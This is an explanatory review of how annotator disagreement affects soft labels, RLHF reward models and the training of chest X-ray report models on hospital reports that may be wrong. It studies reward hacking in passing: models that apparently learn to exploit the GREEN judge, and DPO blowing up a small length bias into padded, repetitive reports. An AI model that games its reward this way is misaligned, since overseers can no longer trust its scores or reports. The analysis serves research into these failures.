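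The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Aroyo and Welty's examples are sentences, which may have no single correct meaning. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues for keeping disagreement partly because merged labels often fail to represent a population's opinions. That is a good reason when the question is whether a joke is offensive, but a biopsy result doesn't need to represent anyone's opinion. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that the boundary between tasks with a single truth and tasks without one is poorly defined, and mentions disagreement in medical diagnosis as a sign of this, though doctors can disagree about a question that has a definite answer.

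The reply works less well for some other skin conditions. The photographs that Dolphin and Knowles used have four labels for fungal infections that differ only in where the infection is on the body. Two dermatologists who choose different labels from these four may agree about everything a laboratory could test. Such differences in definition require a better list of labels, because neither a biopsy nor a soft label would settle them.

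Even for melanoma, disagreement can be useful, because it is often worth knowing how ignorant the experts are. In a talk reported in AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Lora Aroyo on data quality and diversity* (2024), Aroyo said that a statement with 95% of the votes is likely to be more certain than one with 70%. That can be true without truth being relative, and without the vote share being a probability. Suppose every dermatologist thinks a spot has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 70% chance of being a haemangioma. If each names only the likelier condition, they all vote for haemangioma, and the votes don't record the 30% chance of melanoma. Ranked lists would record melanoma as the second choice, but its weight would come from a convention.

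### Uses that survive the reply

A soft label can still show which cases need another opinion or a biopsy, except where the dermatologists make the same mistake. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted skin cases by whether three, two or none of a panel's dermatologists agreed. Both their AI model and the dermatologists who had originally seen the cases were less accurate when the panel disagreed. Some of this drop in accuracy results from the study's design, because the same panel supplied the correct answers. Cino and colleagues' study doesn't have this problem, and its dermatologists also agreed less on the images they got wrong more often.

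Soft labels can also show how much a test score depends on who was on the panel, as in Stutz and colleagues' study. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that scoring with probabilities instead of single labels can change the ranking of models. According to that paper, it is still an open question whether training with probabilities produces better models by the same measure.

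Some systems give a list of diagnoses long enough to include the right one a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) found that when developers used voted labels to set the length and aimed for 72%, the lists' coverage of the experts' own answers fell short of that target by 10% on average. Using soft labels instead removed this shortfall. This is useful if the list is meant to include what a dermatologist would consider, but it can't guarantee that the list includes the patient's actual disease.

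The same soft label can help a doctor decide whether to do a biopsy. In the invented example, a one-in-three share for melanoma would be a good reason to do one, while a doctor who saw only the merged answer, "haemangioma", would have reason to leave the spot alone. The exact share matters little here, because a biopsy would probably be worthwhile even if the share were much lower.

The reply does rule out treating the share as the probability of disease without checking. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. It tests whether models' confidence matches the spread of opinion among nine simulated dermatologists per image, whose opinions are generated by adding typical mistakes to the image's existing label. A model that was rightly certain of a biopsy-proven melanoma would therefore count as overconfident. The test measures how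 well a model predicts doctors' doubts, which is a reasonable aim but different from predicting cancer. Researchers could check whether the shares also work as probabilities of disease by taking all the lesions with a share of about 30% for melanoma and counting how many turned out to be melanomas.

The effect of a soft label also depends on the kind of answer the model gives. A classifier that learns to reproduce the example's soft label would give melanoma 0.33, so the disagreement would still be visible. A policy that has to name one condition, and is rewarded with that condition's share of the soft label, would earn 0.44 for haemangioma and 0.33 for melanoma. It would earn the most by answering "haemangioma" every time, as it would with the merged label, so the split among dermatologists could be missing from its answers even though the soft label preserves it in the data. This follows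 from the arithmetic rather than from an experiment.

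## Reward models trained on split votes

A soft label can preserve a split among annotators that is then hidden by a policy that has to name one diagnosis. In RLHF, fitting the reward model can also hide the split. Suppose ten radiologists compare two reports on the same chest X-ray, one saying that it shows pneumonia and the other that it doesn't. Six prefer the first report and four prefer the second.

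### From ten votes to a policy

Let g be the gap between the two reports' scores, and P the probability of preferring the pneumonia report that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that gap. Fitting the reward model to all ten votes means choosing g to minimise this loss:

loss = −6 ln P − 4 ln(1 − P)

Each vote for the pneumonia report raises the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote against it lowers the gap in proportion to P. With six votes for and four against, these effects cancel when 6(1 − P) = 4P, which gives P = 0.6 and a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hundred radiologists who split 60 to 40 would produce the same gap.

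Developers often keep only the majority label. The loss is then −ln P, which falls as the gap widens, so the gap keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that a loss like this may have no minimum, and they add a penalty on the squares of the scores. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the gap stops growing at about 3.9, the value that would mean 98% of radiologists preferred the pneumonia report. When the model is trained on all ten votes, the same penalty barely changes the gap, which becomes 0.40.

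A real reward model limits the damage because it scores many films with one network. Suppose a thousand films look alike to the network, and each reader has a 60% chance of preferring the pneumonia report on any of them. With three readers per film, the majority chooses pneumonia on about 65% of the films, which gives a reward gap of 0.61. With nine readers, the majority chooses it on about 73%, and the gap is 1.01. A single vote per film gives the correct gap of 0.41 on average, so reducing nine votes to a majority label can misrepresent the split more than using one vote does.

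Developers then train the policy on these scores. The best possible policy multiplies the starting odds of the pneumonia report by exp(g/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. With all ten votes, that factor is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy reports pneumonia for each starting rate.

| Share at the start | All votes, β = 1 | All votes, β = 0.1 | Majority label, β = 1 | Majority label, β = 0.1 |
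|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | 34% | over 99.9% |

The policy matches the radiologists' 60% only in the first cell, where it starts out evenly split and β is 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive this condition in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and argue that language models rarely meet it. They generated pairs of responses with two small language models and found that the starting model often gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is a cause, because each added word lowers a text's probability. RLHF can therefore almost erase a minority's preference even when the reward model has recorded it correctly.

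Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the best policy matches the reward model's preferences. Their first version could produce meaningless text, so they restricted the bonus to responses that were plausible under the starting model. This reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. Matching makes sense for their example of a restaurant choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one. But for the radiologists' split, one report that explained the doubt would be more useful than a matching policy, which would report pneumonia in six runs out of ten for the same patient and rule it out in the other four.

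Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, can also go wrong with one-sided labels. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an artificial test in which DPO overfitted and a variant, Identity Preference Optimization, did not. The variant aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. By its formula, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, a unanimous label leads to odds of about 148 to 1 for the preferred answer, and a 6–4 vote to about 2.7 to 1.

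### Two films with the same vote

Suppose ten radiologists read each of two films. The first film has a faint density that could be early pneumonia or overlapping blood vessels. All ten looked at the density, and six leaned towards pneumonia. The second film has a patch behind the heart that is obvious once someone points to it, but only six of the ten noticed it.

1. Both films have the same record, six votes for the pneumonia report and four against.
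2. The loss depends only on the votes and the gap, so the best-fitting gap is 0.41 for both films.
3. If the policy starts out even and β is 0.1, it will report pneumonia 98% of the time for both films.
4. The right report on the first film says that the finding is uncertain and perhaps recommends a CT scan. The right report on the second says that there is a patch and that it looks like pneumonia.
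5. Any rule that uses only these votes treats the two films alike, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

In this example, the policy gets the second film right but gives far too confident an answer on the first. It could easily have got the second wrong. If only four radiologists had noticed the patch, the gap would be −0.41 and the policy would answer "no pneumonia" 98% of the time. The same 6–4 vote could arise on a third film, where six radiologists mistook a fold of skin for a patch and the other four were right.

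The reward model learns to predict votes. If both kinds of film split radiologists 60 to 40, the best prediction is the same for both, so telling them apart would not reduce the loss, even though the model also receives the image and could learn that the films look different.

Adding a third report could help distinguish shared uncertainty from disagreement. If the radiologists also ranked a report that says "possible pneumonia, CT advised", most of them might put it first for the first film, where everyone is unsure. For the second, six would put the definite pneumonia report first and four the definite denial. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, states more generally that when raters differ in ways nobody has recorded, choices between pairs can't reveal the mix of preferences among them, and rankings of at least three responses are needed to identify it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman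 and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that three-way comparisons are necessary.

Rankings would show that the radiologists fall into two camps, but not which camp is right. Six who saw a real patch would rank the reports the same way as six who mistook a skin fold for one. The method also relies on radiologists knowing when they are unsure. If they were all confident about the ambiguous film, its rankings would look like those for the second film.

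### What else a developer could record

Several kinds of extra data would help to separate an ambiguous film from one with a missed patch:

| Extra data | Ambiguous film | Missed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat reading, after a colleague points to the spot | Readers stay divided | Most of the four change their minds |
| Each reader's identity, over many films | The four have no history of missing patches | The four may often miss patches that others find |
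| Confidence | Most readers are unsure | Most readers are sure, on both sides |
| Marks showing the location | Both sides mark the same spot | Only the six mark it |
| Outcomes, over many similar films | Some patients have pneumonia and others don't | Nearly all the patients have it |

Pointing to the spot matters because simply having a reader read the film again a month later could give the same result whether they noticed a patch they had missed or changed their mind about an ambiguous one. A plain repeat would mainly show whether the reader's answer is stable. Pointing also puts some pressure on the reader to agree, although the fractures in Duggan and colleagues' panels suggest that it works well for findings that are obvious on a second look.

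Knowing which reader cast each vote allows developers to estimate each reader's error rates with Dawid and Skene's method, but the method fails when readers share errors. Confidence is easy to collect, but in CheXthought the confident readings matched the original reports only slightly more often than the hedged ones. A reader who missed a patch also has no reason to feel unsure. Location marks are probably the most direct evidence that one reader noticed something another did not, if readers also mark the spots they considered and dismissed.

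One patient's outcome can settle whether they had pneumonia, but not whether the X-ray showed it. An ambiguous film is still ambiguous if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. To measure how ambiguous such films are, developers need outcomes for many of them.

### When raters answer with different information

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. For the film with the missed patch, the hidden context is whether the radiologist noticed the patch. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students.

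A reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that a response wins against the alternatives. With two responses, this ranking matches the majority preference, but with more it can give a surprising result.

Suppose the ten radiologists also see a clumsily worded copy of the "no pneumonia" report, which all of them like less than the original. The pneumonia report beats both versions 6–4, so it wins 60% of the votes in its comparisons. The original "no pneumonia" report loses 4–6 to the pneumonia report but beats the copy 10–0, so it wins 70%. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the fitted score for "no pneumonia" is about 0.3 higher than the score for "pneumonia". If β is 0.1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either report, it would end up giving the "no pneumonia" report about 21 times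 as often as the pneumonia report. Six of the ten radiologists prefer the pneumonia report, but the result is reversed because all ten prefer the original "no pneumonia" report to its clumsy copy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model will normally still rank responses by their average value to raters if hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every response. Missed findings don't meet this condition, because a radiologist who overlooks a patch will mark down only the reports that mention it. If most radiologists overlook the patch, collecting more of their votes will confirm the wrong ranking.

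A further theorem, similar to the argument about the two films, is that no method that receives only comparisons can always recover the responses' average value to raters, even with unlimited data. This is because votes don't record how much a choice matters. Suppose six radiologists see a mention of possible pneumonia as a minor nuisance, while four think leaving it out would be dangerous. The vote is 6–4 against mentioning it, even if the four care ten times as much.

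### Reward models and divided raters

These results describe ideal fits. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens with real votes, using two datasets of human judgements about chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. The earlier public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement.

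Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested them on held-out pairs. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the reward model gave to the response it favoured, where 0.5 means no preference. The table shows the averages for models trained on majority labels and for models trained on every individual vote.

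| Raters' judgements | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every vote weakened the models' preferences, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but it did so for both kinds of pair. Even these weaker preferences can have a large effect on a policy. A probability of 0.66 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.66, which would multiply the odds of the favoured response by more than 700 if β were 0.1.

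This doesn't contradict the earlier derivation, in which the reward model had the votes on the pair it was scoring. Here the pairs were new, so the models had to predict disagreement from the text. They gave smaller score gaps to pairs that most people called a tie, which suggests that they could detect responses of similar quality, but they did not detect when some people strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

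Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, a judge allowed to declare a tie picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 73.8% of those they disagreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, so the judge was somewhat less decisive when annotators disagreed.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the team read samples of the diverging pairs and noted one or more causes for each. Length or level of detail was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors or made-up content in 14% and 24%. Some annotators may have missed the errors, while others noticed them but didn't think they mattered much. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), so the percentages are rough.

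Most of these disagreements were therefore about style or what the user wanted, and none of the experiments involved medical images. They don't directly show that a reward model would be just as decisive when radiologists disagree about what an X-ray shows. The loss is the same whatever causes the split, which supports that inference, but disputed images may be easier to recognise than divisive chatbot responses. Raghu and colleagues trained a model specifically to pick out disputed retinal photographs, and it did so quite well.

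### Scores with a spread

A standard reward model gives each response one number, so it can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then:

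P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A 60% preference means the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.25. But a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives the same result as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, so the vote on one pair can't determine the spread. The model has to learn it from how the two responses compare with other responses.

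Researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful. The reward model's training data didn't include which instruction each person had followed. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-spread version of the model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes alone, and 0.53 for both together. The lower share for the combined votes indicates that the model had detected signs of the conflict.

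Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by also using ties and the strength of each preference. In their version, a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. They trained the model to predict the share of people who would choose each of these answers.

If the cut-offs are fixed, the spread can be estimated from the votes on a single pair. Suppose the mean difference between A and B is 0.5. If the spread of the difference is also 0.5, the group mildly favours A, with about 50% preferring A, 48% calling it a tie and 2% preferring B. If the spread is 2, the group is divided, with about 50% still preferring A but only 19% calling it a tie and 31% preferring B.

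Zhang and colleagues flagged a pair as divided when the difference between the means was small relative to the spreads. On MultiPref, this method distinguished significantly diverging pairs from high-agreement pairs with an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a standard reward model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the gain was smaller, from 0.482 to 0.582. The new model predicted which response people preferred about as accurately as the standard one.

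An AUC of 0.615 is still low, so a developer who sent flagged pairs to experts would waste much of the experts' time and miss many disputes. The gain looks large because the standard model scored slightly worse than chance. A different model, which predicted the full range of individual ratings, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

Even a perfect estimate of the spread wouldn't distinguish the two X-rays, because both have the same 6–4 vote. It would show that the radiologists disagree, but not whether the image is ambiguous or some of them missed something.

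Siththaranjan and colleagues tried using the spread to penalise responses that divide people, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Their two distributional models did so 30.5% and 32.1% of the time with average scores, but 20.3% and 13.4% of the time with the cautious scores. With the cautious scores, they were also slightly worse than the standard model at identifying helpful responses.

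With the X-rays, the cautious method would probably favour a report such as "possible pneumonia", which no radiologist strongly opposes. That wording suits the ambiguous film, but on the other film it would weaken a correct finding because four people had overlooked the patch.

A reward model can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to disagreement. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model several outputs, each with its own mean and spread, and trained the policy partly on the worst case among them. The spread is meant to reflect the reward model's confidence. More training data should reduce that kind of uncertainty, but the radiologists would still be divided however many similar votes the developers collected.

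### Should developers leave out disputed pairs?

Split votes are hard to interpret, so developers might prefer to train only on comparisons that people agree on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this approach with summaries of online posts. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the full range of agreement, and a random sample. They tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons.

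The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor think that pairs with high agreement are often too easy because one summary is obviously worse. A model trained only on such pairs learns less about finer differences in quality.

However, the most accurate model was not the best at assessing factual consistency. The team also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For factual consistency with the article, the rank correlation was 0.75 for the high-agreement model and only 0.35 for the one trained on the full range. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.74, respectively. Disputed pairs may therefore help a reward model learn about some qualities while making it worse at assessing factual accuracy. For X-ray reports, that loss would outweigh the gain. But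 the model trained on the random sample also did well on consistency, at 0.69, so disputed pairs don't always have this effect.

The data that Gooding and Mansoor used also give a reason to examine disagreements before discarding them. The researchers who collected the data agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussion. Some researchers may have given in to their colleagues, but many of the original splits were probably oversights or misunderstandings rather than lasting differences in taste.

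### Radiologists' votes as training data

No published study seems to have trained a reward model on individual radiologists' votes about what an image shows. One reason is the amount of feedback required from radiologists, which the review *Decoding large language models for radiology* says has held back RLHF in the field. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for this feedback by using automated scores based on existing reports. *MRScore* (2024) trains a reward model for radiology reports on rankings by GPT-4, which it treats as a simulation of human rankings. Neither approach records how radiologists disagree about an image.

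Other projects use doctors' preferences but not their separate readings. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* (2024) treats differences between radiologists as differences in priorities, such as how much weight to give to fluency or clinical accuracy. But two radiologists who both care only about accuracy can still disagree about what a patch in an image shows. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, experts wrote tables of rewards for the model's decisions. These tables record how bad each mistake would be, so they address the threshold for acting rather than what the photograph shows.

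The votes most suitable for training reward models come from studies that used them only for testing. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), radiologists saw a chest X-ray with an AI report and a radiologist's original report, and judged which was more useful. In more than 60% of cases, at least one radiologist considered the AI report as good as or better than the original. For abnormal films from one hospital collection, the radiologists agreed in 38% of cases that the original was more accurate or descriptive. Because they had the image in front of them, their votes could reflect differences in what they saw as well as in taste.

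For *CRIMSON* (2026), three chest radiologists scored two candidate reports for each of 100 cases, from 1 for a dangerous report to 5 for one equivalent to the correct report. If the three scores were kept separate, a developer could train on how much they differ, though 100 cases are very few. However, the radiologists judged the candidates against an existing reference report, so a candidate that described a real patch would lose marks if the reference report omitted it.

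## X-ray report models and training on faulty answer keys

Radiologists' votes are scarce, but researchers can use hundreds of thousands of old chest X-ray reports from hospitals. Some developers now train models to write new reports, using the old ones to determine the reward. Each reward depends on what one radiologist wrote about the film, so a model can lose reward for finding something that radiologist missed.

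### Turning old reports into rewards

CheXalign, which Hein and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, starts with a vision-language model that can already write reports. It then works like this:

1. The model writes four drafts for one film.
2. An automatic judge scores each draft by comparing it with the hospital's report.
3. The draft with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the draft with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. The other two are left out.
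4. DPO, or one of its variants, makes the preferred draft more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Hein and colleagues tried two judges, neither of which receives the image. GREEN is a language model that evaluates chest X-ray reports, and BERTScore is a general measure of how similar two texts are. The team built pairs from 80,000 films for one report-writing model and from about 148,000 for a newer one.

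Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, use reinforcement learning with a reward based on separate findings. Their model writes eight drafts for each of 1,000 films. GPT-4.1 splits every draft into short statements, such as "no pleural effusion", and a language model checks which of the 14 CheXpert labels the statements support. The reward compares these with the film's stored labels, which the CheXpert program extracted from the hospital's report. It combines precision (P), the share of the draft's positive findings that are also in the stored labels, with sensitivity (R):

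reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives more weight to sensitivity. Training makes a draft more likely if its reward is above the eight drafts' average, and less likely if it is below. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most RLVR experiments use some version of it.

### A nodule that the first reader missed

Suppose a film shows a pleural effusion and a small nodule. The hospital radiologist reported the effusion but missed the nodule, so the stored labels list only the effusion. With β at 2, the formula gives these rewards:

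| Draft | If the hospital's report omits the nodule | If the report mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion only | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Effusion and nodule | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The draft that describes the X-ray correctly scores 0.83, and the one that repeats the radiologist's mistake scores 1. If some of the eight drafts mention the nodule and others don't, training will make the model less likely to mention it.

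In CheXalign, a draft that mentions the nodule would probably score lower than an otherwise identical draft that doesn't. If the nodule draft scored lowest of the four, it would become the rejected draft.

If the nodule is the only abnormality, the stored label is "no finding". A draft that reports the nodule then matches nothing and scores zero. If all eight drafts report it, they all get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from the film under ordinary GRPO. But for these cases OraPO adds a step that uses DPO to favour the hospital's report over the model's drafts, so training would push the model towards the report that missed the nodule. Chen and colleagues added the step to help with findings the model hadn't yet learned, and it raised average sensitivity from 0.605 to 0.832. The step has a weight of only 5% to 15% in training.

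One film changes a model very little, so the effect of training depends on how often hospital reports mention similar nodules. In the example, mentioning the nodule gets a higher reward on average if at least 27% of such reports mention it. With β at 1, the cut-off would be 50%. OraPO's training also compares drafts within each group, which could shift these figures. Even a model that detects a faint nodule with certainty would get a higher reward by leaving it out if radiologists rarely report such nodules.

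The low cut-off also encourages false alarms. On test films from the CheXpert Plus collection, OraPO's average sensitivity was 0.832, compared with 0.319 for the previous best model, but its precision was 0.237, compared with 0.377. For a typical finding, about three in four of its positive claims didn't match the labels from the report.

Some of those claims could have been real findings that the reports left out, but such omissions probably don't explain most of the mismatches, because precision was about the same (0.234) on 200 films that three radiologists had labelled from the images. Chen and colleagues defend the high sensitivity because a radiologist will check each draft and a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm. That is a judgement about the threshold for reporting a finding, and here β sets that threshold for all 14 findings at once.

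### Longer reports and higher scores

In CheXalign's first results, DPO also made the older of the two models write much longer reports. Its reports averaged 55.8 words before this training, close to the radiologists' average of 58.4. When the team used GREEN both to build the training pairs and to choose the best settings, the average after DPO was 140.2 words. Most of the extra text repeated earlier parts of the report. The preferred drafts in the training pairs were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, so DPO had greatly amplified a small bias.

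Report length varied among the variants of DPO. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each draft, produced reports averaging 71.3 words. A version of DPO with a built-in length penalty still averaged 111.5 words.

To counter the problem, Hein and colleagues divided the GREEN score by the draft's length relative to the radiologist's report:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(relative length, 1)

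A draft twice as long as the report loses half its score, while a shorter draft gets no bonus. To save computing, the team used the new score only to choose among models they had already trained, not to rebuild the training pairs. This alone brought DPO's average length down to 68.7 words.

This correction could slightly worsen the problem of missed findings. If a draft is already as long as the hospital's report, adding a sentence about a nodule that the report missed lowers the draft's score for the extra length as well as for the mismatch.

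After training, the models' reports agreed better with the radiologists' reports. Hein and colleagues extracted the 14 CheXpert findings from both and compared them, averaging four versions of the F1 score. The older model's average rose from 47.9 to as much as 51.7 with GREEN as the judge, and to 54.6 with BERTScore. Surprisingly, BERTScore, a general measure, did better than GREEN, which was designed for radiology. The team suggests that the models may have learned to exploit GREEN more.

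All these scores still depend on the hospital's report being correct. A radiologist checked the models' reports on only three films. In one case, the newer model missed small effusions before the training and found them afterwards, but the hospital's report mentioned them too. The results are good evidence that the models learned to write more like the hospital's radiologists, but they can't show whether the models became better at finding what those radiologists missed.

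### Nine radiologists grade the reports

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, asked nine radiologists to grade hospital reports and AI reports against the images. Their model, MAIRA-X, had learned by copying reports from about two million X-ray studies at the Mayo Clinic, without any reward training. Each report went to three of the radiologists, who graded it without knowing who or what had written it. They gave a 1 if the report had an error that could affect the patient's care, a 2 if it had only minor errors and a 3 if it needed no changes. They were told to ignore style.

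The hospital reports were somewhat better than the AI reports. Averaged over the reviews of 561 studies, 3.0% of hospital reports had a critical error, compared with 4.6% of AI reports. Reviewers found something missing from 8.0% of the hospital reports and 12.7% of the AI reports. They wanted at least one change to about 15% of the hospital reports. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues say that errors in the hospital reports limit any model trained on them.

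But the reviewers often disagreed about which reports had errors. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on rankings from 0 to 1, averaged 0.44 for their scores. The paper calls this moderate, but three reviewers scoring at random would average about 0.33. A W of 0.44 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.16 between two reviewers.

More than 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. Even that figure overstates the agreement, because the study counted two reviewers as agreeing if they changed the same sentence in different ways, or if they both added something to the same report. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reporting preferences and to different thresholds for calling something an error. The reviewers probably also differed in what they detected, since a reviewer who overlooks a small effusion won't notice that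 the report omits it.

The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case in which at least one reviewer had flagged a critical error, and decided by majority whether the error was critical. This lowered the rate of critical errors from 4.6% to 3.1% for AI reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for hospital reports. The gap widened slightly, from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and the AI rate rose from about 1.5 times the hospital rate to about 2.6 times.

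The recheck could only remove critical errors from the count, because the panel didn't look at cases where all three reviewers had seen nothing critical. The panel also wasn't independent, since each original group of reviewers had included one of its members. The lower rates probably better reflect what senior radiologists would call critical, but they don't account for errors that all three reviewers missed.

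A developer could use grades like these as a reward. Unlike CheXalign's scores, they would credit a model for a finding that the hospital's report omits. But with only one reviewer per report, the reward would depend heavily on that reviewer. The study's residents, for example, called more errors critical than the senior radiologists did.

The team also changed what some reports said when preparing the training data. About 9% of the reports had four words or fewer, and these usually meant that the film was normal. On radiologists' advice, the team replaced them with a standard text stating that the lungs are clear and there is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. A radiologist who had written only that a film was normal now appeared to have ruled out each of these findings.

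### When the answer key leaves out uncertainty

*Ran Score* compares the findings in a model's report with those in the hospital's report. The radiologists who set its reference standard marked a finding as present if the report clearly stated it, and as absent if the report ruled it out or called it very unlikely. They left out uncertain findings, which the paper lists as a limitation. The team has since released yes-or-no labels that a language model produced for about 377,000 reports, and suggests that developers use them for training.

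Nobody has yet published a report-writing model trained on these labels, so their effect can only be inferred. Suppose the hospital's report says "possible pneumonia". If developers leave pneumonia out of the reward for that film, the model gets the same reward whether it writes "pneumonia", "possible pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". If they use a program that must turn every phrase into a yes or a no, the model gets the same reward for "possible pneumonia" as for whichever definite answer the program counts it as. Either way, the model gets no extra reward for expressing justified doubt.

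Such a reward wouldn't necessarily make the model overconfident, since a model that had learned to hedge by copying radiologists might continue to do so. But the reward wouldn't give it a reason to keep hedging, and length penalties would favour the single word "pneumonia" over a sentence that explains why the finding is uncertain.

### Are the wrong answers really wrong?

Hein and colleagues suggest RLVR as a next step for report-writing models. Most experiments with faulty answer keys in RLVR use mathematics, where researchers can control how many of the stored answers are wrong.

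Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 answers from a training set whose answers were all supposedly wrong, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different format. Shao and colleagues had trained a model on this set, and its score on a standard mathematics test was within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers. This was one of the early results that suggested wrong answers hardly matter.

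They then used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and a second language model to remove the correct answers, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no filtering mistakes in a final sample of 100.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 8.5% to 10% less accurate after training on answers that were actually wrong than after training on correct ones. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the right format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth of them were wrong.

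Zhu and Kang also tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, some of them designed for noisy data. When half the answers were wrong, none consistently beat standard GRPO, and all did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than standard GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five corrects the rewards using the overall error rate, and it didn't help even though the researchers gave it the true rate.

A second experiment used mistakes people had made in examples for text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a widely used collection by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%), with one person proposing each correction and another checking it. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The five models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the problem isn't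 limited to small models.

### Models that tolerate wrong answers

Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported much more tolerance of wrong answers in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026). They used mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and kept only problems that a model solved in some but not all of its 16 attempts. They then replaced a share of the stored answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer.

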